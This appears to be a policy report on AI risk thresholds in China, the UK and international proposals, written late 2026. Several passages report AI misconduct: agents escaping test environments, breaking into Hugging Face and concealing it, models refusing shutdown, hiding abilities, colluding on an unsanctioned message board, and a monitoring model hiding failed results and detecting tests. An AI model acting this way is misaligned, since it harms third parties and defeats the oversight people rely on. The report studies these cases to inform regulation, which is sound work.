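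It works less well for misuse. Somebody who wants help with a pathogen can use whichever product has the weakest safeguards, even one built to recommend films. The danger comes from the model's abilities, which the developer has to assess before it knows what others will build with the model. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 of TC260's framework showed growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and about loss of control. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control.

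TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's online announcement, credits research institutes, companies and a Cyberspace Administration data centre with helping to write it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three grading factors and adds a separate framework for managing the risks of agents. It also responds to that summer's incidents. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, and it warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

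Like the Korean ministry, TC260 puts growth first, calling the innovative development of AI its foremost task. It wants regulators to use "sandboxes", controlled trials in which companies can make mistakes. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) presented version 2.0's graded approach as part of China's effort to balance innovation with governance. Most products need few safeguards if safeguards match the level of risk.

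The framework is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that it "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). A Chinese company that ignores it would break no law, but might have a harder time with officials who use it to judge a filing. How much each risk level matters in practice therefore depends on decisions that the regulator does not have to explain.

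### Yellow and red lines from Shanghai

Chinese researchers have proposed something much closer to capability thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from TC260's similarly named document and is only a proposal to developers.

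The framework uses red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines to give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed the yellow line as a complement to company policies such as Anthropic's. The title refers to a graph of safety against capability, where a 45-degree line represents equal progress in both. Models below a yellow line would need only basic tests, while those above it would need more rigorous assurance.

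According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protective measures and oversight before continuing, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework includes two sets of test questions for assessing this, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

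That wording has the same gap as "meaningful uplift", but the named tests make it more usable because two evaluators can at least run the same questions. Such questions are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one, so they suit a yellow line more than a red one.

The laboratory tested real models against these lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. Every model fell in the green or yellow zone, below the red lines, and none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. That result is now dated, because AISI has since measured rapid growth in models' hacking abilities. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February, in a paper with the same title.

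The two organizations published version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026. It has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Four months later, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI adapted the approach to open-weight models. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu.ai, was one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of companies with published safety frameworks. Three Z.AI staff contributed to the new document, but the document is a guide for developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to holding back a model.

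In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should set their test triggers more conservatively when they plan to publish a model's weights. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model and a filter on the company's servers stops 90 of them. If the company publishes the weights, people can run the model without the filter, so the same test result implies 100 unblocked attempts instead of 10. The company also cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues do not specify how much more conservative the triggers should be. They want developers to judge this from where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope.

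They also leave loss of control out of the risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it does.

### A definition without a compute number

Qiao and colleagues wrote their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization that grew out of a yearly event hosted by the Chinese government. Qiao Qian works at Renmin University, Zeng Yi at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, and from SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. The report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country, so it is not evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

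It defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability", together with the agents and robots that people build on them. It sets no threshold for parameters or training compute, mainly because the frontier moves as technology improves and conditions of use change. A model becomes more capable when a company gives it new tools, wider permissions or access to other systems, even though its training compute stays the same. Computation used after training also improves performance on difficult problems, and a specialized model can be dangerous without being large.

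These are good reasons for a study, which only has to choose its subject. But a regulator has to know on any given day which companies must report, and "the frontier of capability" would let a developer argue that its model was slightly behind. South Korea's decree contains a similar phrase but attaches it to a number, so a developer can make that argument only if its model is above 10^26.

Qiao and colleagues do favour another kind of threshold, based on capabilities. Where harm could be widespread and difficult to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds "set in advance", and to remain able to roll a system back or shut it down. They do not propose values for these thresholds. They also say that work which could lead to superintelligence needs particular caution until researchers have shown that it can be controlled.

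The report also assesses how prepared 24 countries are, including China and South Korea. Only about a fifth had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. The assessment relies on public information, and several of its indicators are based on whether a law or an institution exists. Korea's safety duties could therefore earn credit on those indicators even while they apply to no model.

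### What outsiders can check

South Korea's compute figure is the easiest part of either system to check from abroad. Researchers can estimate a model's training compute and compare it with 10^26, but they cannot check the other two conditions this way because those depend on the ministry's judgement. Companies submit their risk assessments to the ministry and have no general duty to publish them, so outsiders might learn little about how well a developer had managed the risks, even if its model clearly qualified.

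TC260 publishes the Chinese framework in Chinese and English, so anyone can follow how it changes from year to year, but nobody has to publish the risk level assigned to a system. A foreign government therefore could not tell whether a Chinese company had graded its model honestly, or whether an official had disagreed. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Another official said in the same report that regular professional testing still had to be developed for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

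The Shanghai lines are easier to test because they refer to public benchmarks and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A foreign institute can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run the benchmarks without asking the company or the Chinese government. If the model scored above a yellow line, the institute could publish the result, but no Chinese rule would require the developer to respond.

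## The United Kingdom: expert testing without a legal line

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the institutes best equipped to test frontier models, and it usually does so with the developers' help. But no British rule would require a developer to respond to the results. The country has no compute threshold, and officials have no specific power to stop the release of a dangerous model. In November 2026 a committee of MPs listed missing risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. Twelve days later the prime minister proposed four international "guardrails", none of which contains a threshold.

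### Testing by invitation

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the Bletchley summit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the Institute as the world's first state-sponsored organization to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its main task is to test new models before and after release. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. That year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that ministers had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

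The Institute is a research organization inside a government department, and it depends on companies for access to their models. This has advantages. Developers have allowed its researchers to test models with the cyber safeguards disabled, and a company may be franker with researchers than with an inspector who could fine it. Britain also gets evidence about American models without first settling how far its law applies to companies in California.

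But under a voluntary system, a developer can also refuse to share a model, even the one that outsiders most need to see. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

As under the American testing agreements, the company also decides how to respond to a bad result. British ministers can warn possible victims, but no official can make a developer delay a release. In April 2026, two ministers warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

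### The promise of binding regulation

Labour promised to change this in its 2024 election manifesto, which committed it to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This wording described which companies the rules would cover but set no numerical threshold. After winning the election, the Labour government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to introduce.

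By October 2026 it had not introduced one. Rough found only a related power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it. A power designed mainly for illegal content would also be an awkward basis for rules about biological weapons or loss of control.

Concern about growth probably explains much of the delay. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, one peer said that the UK "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer disagreed, and noted that ministers were willing to legislate on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety.

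Britain also depends on American suppliers, which gives the government a reason not to antagonize them. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July that the government was concentrating on spreading the use of AI and on a few specialities, such as drug discovery and the design of certain chips, rather than trying to spend large sums of public money on a frontier language model. His evidence appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

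The growth argument is weaker for the largest developers than for start-ups. Large developers that sell in the EU already have to assess their models and report serious incidents there, so a British law that accepted the same documents would add little work. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the 2024 promise relied heavily on hypothetical abilities that have since become real. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of new security flaws.

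In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further and called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This body would supervise far more than the "handful of companies" in the manifesto, so it would need its own threshold for what to cover. Without one, it could spend most of its time on ordinary products.

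### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The government had a more urgent reason to reconsider after the summer of 2026. On 7 September Narayan told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. In each case, people gave an AI agent a task, usually with some rules or details of its surroundings, and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. The agents then acted in ways nobody had intended. Some reached real computer systems, some coordinated with one another without permission, and some tried to get real people to do things for them.

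The break-in at Hugging Face was the best-known case. OpenAI's agents left an internal test environment, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

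Narayan asked Parliament to consider the context of the incidents, all of which happened during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some test environments were badly configured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some agents had been told they were in a simulation and continued to operate on that assumption after they reached the real internet. In his view, existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented every case.

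If known precautions would have worked, that is reassuring about the technology, but it also means that some of the world's best-funded developers had failed to take them, and no British rule required them to. Narayan also noted that the organizations affected had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. A company could therefore meet all of its government's requirements and still be harmed by another company's experiment.

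AISI's own incident was awkward for a body that advises others on safe testing. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. After detecting the problem, it stopped all related activity, investigated and published the results. It is now limiting internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they happen and strengthening the isolation of its test systems.

The government responded mainly with funding and guidance. It committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team that can respond to incidents involving agents. Narayan said ministers would consider strengthening protections through existing cybersecurity frameworks, a planned statutory code or technical guidance. He did not announce a new duty for frontier developers.

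MPs and peers had begun to ask for a law. Three days before the statement, the chair of a parliamentary science committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allowed for a law but did not promise one.

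### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business and Trade Committee also had difficulty getting answers. In early September it complained to AISI's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned AISI in public on 13 October. The same day it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

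Its first report followed on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs found that the UK has none, or not enough, of the following:

1. definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds;
2. legal powers to get access to models;
3. independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. controls on training, containment and internal use before release;
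5. evidence that a model is safe before its release;
6. mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model;
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. liability for harm, and redress for the people who suffer it;
10. protection for whistleblowers.

The committee recommends closing all ten, and several depend on one another. If Parliament gave ministers only the seventh, a power to halt models, they could halt one without explaining what level of danger justified doing so. Developers would then face the same uncertainty as under the American export-control directive of June 2026. If Parliament adopted only the first, it would have a threshold but no right to the evidence that a model had crossed it.

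The fourth and sixth gaps are most relevant to the summer's incidents. A threshold that applied only at release would have had no effect, because the agents were still in testing or development. California's officials did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers it. A British law that clearly covered internal testing would therefore fill a gap that exists elsewhere too.

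A rule on internal testing would be hard to enforce abroad, and the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make safe internal testing a condition of selling in Britain, and a large developer might accept that to keep its customers. The condition would affect a company much less if it publishes its weights and sells nothing in the country. Published weights also make the eighth gap important, because an order to halt a model comes too late once people have downloaded it.

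### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

The MPs want "Government, accountable to Parliament" to decide what level of risk is acceptable, with advice from researchers and industry. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 instead let each company choose its own limit, which it then has to justify or publish.

The democratic case for the committee's position is strong, because voters can remove a government that sets the limit badly but not a company's board. But ministers also have conflicting interests. They want investment and growth, and the government has gone more than two years without delivering the law it promised. A minister with the power to set a threshold could make it very lax or never set it. Parliament could reduce this risk by fixing a deadline for the first thresholds and requiring ministers to publish their reasons.

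The committee praises AISI's work but points out that it "is not a regulator". Keeping it that way makes sense, because companies might share less with a body that could punish them, and because AISI would have had to judge its own accident if it had enforced rules on containing agents. A separate regulator could use AISI's measurements, as long as the law guaranteed access to the models.

The committee's view on growth is nearly the opposite of that held by the government's more cautious supporters. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the recent incidents have damaged that trust. It also thinks Britain could sell testing and assurance to other countries.

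The MPs did not expect thresholds to be enough and suggested that the UK might need five approaches together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would differ from a threshold because Parliament would name the result it wanted, and a regulator or court would judge whether the developer had done enough to achieve it. Such a duty would not become outdated as quickly as a test score, but developers would know less in advance about what they had to do.

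### The Institute's letter to the prime minister

A warning from inside the government changed its tone. In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

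*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their two-part argument at length. They argue first that AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. They also argue that nobody has a method to ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developer intends, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable models. If both trends continue, AI systems will do more of the development while people become less able to check it.

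Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, because agents produce far more material than people can read. When the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. The share rose to 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Perhaps a plausible explanation made the violations look acceptable. The model also hid failed results from reviewers.

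A regulator could build a threshold from this kind of test. For example, it could plant 1,000 violations in the records of a developer's agents and require the monitoring system to catch at least 990. A developer that failed would have to add human reviewers, or stop leaving its agents unsupervised, until it passed. A monitor that relied on GPT-6.2 Astra alone would probably fail by a wide margin.

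In the same evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it could pass and then miss more violations in ordinary work. The regulator would therefore need to plant some violations in real records, which would require regular access to the company's systems.

### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees, that he would publish the letter. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The prime minister proposed four principles as the start of "a conversation about global guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office also set them out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where it named the agreement he hopes to reach the "Manchester Compact".

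The table applies the five parts of a usable threshold to each of them.

| Guardrail | What it measures | Value | Who measures | What follows | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Whether people can detect and correct a failure | None | Nobody named | Somebody intervenes | Nobody |
| Transparency: developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | What developers disclose | None | Developers, about themselves | Governments and the public learn of the risk | Nobody |
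| Independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage risks | The quality of a company's risk management | None | Independent experts, possibly inside the companies | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| AI for good: the public can trust AI, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Public confidence and access to models | None | Nobody named | Developers restrict access | Nobody |

The first and last, that people should control AI and that it should do good, are still principles. Almost every government and developer could agree to both, and an outsider could not show that any of them had broken the agreement.

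Transparency is closer to a commitment because it specifies who has to act. To turn it into a rule, governments would need to define an incident and set a deadline. They should not copy California's definitions, which depend mostly on death, injury or enormous damage. A compact could instead require a report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters a computer system its operator had no permission to use, a test the Hugging Face attack would clearly have met.

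Independent verification is the guardrail where Britain has the most to offer, because AISI already does this work. Burnham suggested that experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", similar to the arrangement in the American SAFE AI Act. But he did not say what should happen if the experts find a company's precautions inadequate. If such a finding has no consequence, they would be in the same position as AISI is now.

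The fourth guardrail conflicts with another part of British policy. Burnham wants developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". In July Narayan had praised open-source software because a child in his constituency could build on it at almost no cost, and hoped for the same in AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them. The government could reconcile these aims by letting developers publish the weights only of models below a capability threshold, but it would have to decide where to set that threshold.

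Burnham's office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 2 December, Faisal reported that they were still forthcoming. If the standards include tests and passing scores, they could supply the values missing from the table. Without those values, the guardrails would be little more definite than the Bletchley Declaration, although their demand for independent checks goes further than most of that text.

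At home, Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said the government would pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and some IT providers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a developer lost control of an AI agent that then attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the developer would have no equivalent duty as a developer.

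The need for faster reporting was already clear. A few days earlier, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also told MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Britain as convener of the G20

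Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the UK had no monopoly on wisdom, and described its role as bringing other countries together during its G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered those countries the Institute's expertise. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The G20 is a better forum than the Seoul summit in one important way, because the United States, China, the EU and South Korea are all members. A G20 threshold would cover the home governments of nearly all the leading developers. But the group works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so any member could insist on weaker wording or ignore the result.

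Krasodomski (2026), of the London policy institute Chatham House, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that Britain should help other middle powers cooperate. The two approaches could support each other. Middle powers could first agree on common tests and incident definitions, then give Washington and Beijing a detailed proposal to accept or amend. If the larger powers refused, middle powers could make those tests a condition of selling in their own markets.

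*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, another Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), considers how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommends preparing for such a crisis. Thresholds suit this kind of preparation because, after a disaster, governments would have strong public support for action but little time to argue about test methods. Draft thresholds that their experts had already tried out would be very useful.

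The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). At the pace AISI measured for cyberattacks, the length of tasks models can complete would grow more than fivefold in a year. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. The companies could agree to earlier testing by AISI without waiting for a treaty.

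Britain's own laws will also affect how well it can persuade other governments. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the leading labs were worried and had told him that intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but he was asking other governments to support independent checks that British law does not require. Byrne's committee has begun collecting evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention in 2027. If, before then, Parliament gave the Institute a legal right to examine models, Britain could show other members how such access works.

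## The 2026 call for an international body that acts when thresholds are crossed

Ten weeks before Burnham proposed his guardrails, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, began an appeal for an institution that brings governments together when AI models cross capability thresholds. None of Burnham's four guardrails includes such an institution. The official text of the appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September 2026.

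The leaders refer to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They begin with a principle, that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and then make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
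2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

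The demand on companies is oddly worded, because a company's own protocol cannot make a test mandatory. That requires a law, which the leaders do not promise to pass. Eight of the signatory countries belong to the EU, where developers must already evaluate the largest models. Signatories without such a law would need to pass one to make testing mandatory.

The leaders are also cautious about the institution. They ask UN members only to "explore" it, give it no deadline or budget, and name no thresholds.

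### Signatories and absentees

The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a Finnish press release from the same day, gives the same totals.

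A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries. The launch list has only 20, but another government may have joined overnight, since the appeal was open to more leaders.

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as absent from the signatories, and South Korea is not on the launch list either. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. Some smaller developers, such as Canada's Cohere and the UAE's G42, are based in signatory countries, but none of the companies with the most capable models are.

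Seven weeks later, some of the absent governments signed a related text, the Paris Declaration, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. It credits the September call with helping to lay the groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Signing the declaration did not commit France, Japan or the UK to the institution that Støre and Stubb want, because the text does not mention one.

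Companies also signed the declaration, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise is useful after a summer in which agents escaped from tests, but the declaration doesn't specify any test result that would require a developer to use the mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, thinks it lacks enforcement power. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

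### Six steps from a test result to a decision

Suppose governments agree that a model crosses a cyber threshold if it takes over a well-defended test network, without human help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts. In March an American developer's unreleased model succeeds 14 times. Before governments can act on this together, six things have to be in place.

| Step | In the example | What exists in December 2026 |
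|---|---|---|
| Definition | 10 of 20 attempts on a named test network | No shared value for any danger |
| Detection | Somebody runs the test before release | Tests by companies, government institutes and outside evaluators, often by invitation |
| Report | The developer tells its government, which tells the others | Some duties to report incidents or training compute to one's own regulator |
| Verification | An independent team repeats the test | National institutes and private evaluators, but no international inspectors |
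| Meeting | Governments meet within days | Several forums, none of which has to meet |
| Decision | Governments agree on safeguards, a delay or a halt | Nothing |

The thresholds have to be defined first, and the leaders did not specify whose thresholds they meant. If a company's own thresholds counted, governments would already have had reason to meet. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its biological threshold, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. But under that rule, a company could avoid an international meeting by rewriting its policy. Shared thresholds would prevent this, but governments have not produced any since they promised at Seoul to work on them.

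Governments have made the most progress on detection. Britain's AISI could run the test in the example, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration want an existing network of national institutes to make test methods and results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. The main gap is access, since British and American testers still depend largely on a developer's consent.

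Reporting is less advanced. In the example, nothing has gone wrong yet, so a law requiring accident reports would not apply. No developer or government has a general duty to tell other countries about a worrying test result. In Paris, governments and companies recognized the value of sharing information about incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include the 14 successes, but they only explored whether a mechanism for this would help.

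Verification requires both repeating tests on known models, which a competent institute can do if it gets access, and finding models that nobody has reported. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible way to find unreported models, followed by remote sensing (such as infrared images of data centres), inspections, and tracking features built into chips. These methods can reveal that somebody has enough computing power to train a frontier model, but they cannot show what the model can do.

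Governments could hold the meeting in an existing forum, such as the UN Security Council or the G20, but reaching a decision would be much harder. The US might consider the developer's safeguards sufficient, the EU might want to restrict the model to vetted customers, and China might want it kept off the market. Under the September call, the institution could convene these governments but could not settle their disagreement.

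### Two published designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions that would go further, borrowing from the rules for nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and sets safeguards for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts members' exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with those safeguards.

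In Belfield's version, a company planning a training run above a compute threshold, which he puts at about 10^26 FLOP, would have to notify its own government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment. An International AI Agency would develop common standards for these national rules and monitor whether states and companies follow them. It would start by comparing companies' published policies with the findings of outside evaluators, then try remote monitoring, and eventually audit data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any non-compliant state until it complied.

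A dangerous test result would not trigger this penalty. National regulators would deal with the model in the example, and the agency would step in only if the United States failed to apply the agreed safeguards.

The plan relies on chips being easier to control than software. Belfield found that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control, while a single company carries out many of the steps in making advanced chips. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. But a state that lost access would keep the chips it already had, so an export ban in March would not stop a release in April. Belfield acknowledges other weaknesses, including smuggling, resentment among states that feel excluded, and further tension with China. He also concedes that the case for the plan would weaken if better algorithms let developers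 train frontier models with much less computation.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would apply to the model itself. A network of national AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Public evaluators would repeatedly test any model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The evaluators would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable. If they found it unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

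| | Agency and chip agreement | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rules | Training compute, about 10^26 FLOP | Training compute, at a level the institutes choose |
| What triggers action | A state does not follow the agency's safeguards | The institutes find a model's risk unacceptable |
| What then happens | Members stop selling the state advanced chips | The state pauses the model's development |
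| Who must take part | The few states that make advanced chips and their components | At least the United States and China |

The treaty is closer to what Støre and Stubb asked for, because its trigger is how dangerous a particular model is. In the example, evaluators would see the 14 successes during the model's development, and the American government might have to halt the work that month.

However, the most important judgement in the treaty would depend on a young science. Scholefield and colleagues cite AISI's own 2024 view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They would allow the institutes to demand evidence that risks are below quantified levels, but they do not propose the levels. Their list of provisions also has no voting rule for when the American and Chinese institutes disagree, and no penalty for a state that refuses to pause. The chip agreement does have a penalty,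 so governments might do best to combine it with the treaty.

Governments would also have to choose the compute threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the starting point for regulation between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. One would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Meta had already exceeded in 2024 with its largest Llama 3 model.

### Red lines and graded thresholds

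A year before the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, scientists and campaigners had asked governments for outright prohibitions. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA helped organize, at the United Nations in September 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates, two former heads of state, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

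They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that inspectors could verify and governments would enforce. Transformer warned at the time that they would find it hard to turn words into action. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

A red line prohibits a behaviour or capability altogether, while a graded threshold adds duties as a danger grows. Suppose a model must complete ten steps to copy itself to other computers without permission. A red line would prohibit anyone from operating a model that can do this, except in a sealed test environment. Under a graded scheme, a model that completes three steps might need monthly tests, one that completes six might need outside evaluators, and one that completes nine might have to stay unreleased.

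Politicians can explain a single red line more easily than a series of levels, and they don't have to negotiate what each intermediate level requires. But evaluators still need a test to show that a model has crossed it. A red line alone also gives no warning. The Shanghai framework adds yellow lines for this reason, and an international institution would need something similar. If the institution convened governments only when a model had reached a red line, they would meet too late to prepare.

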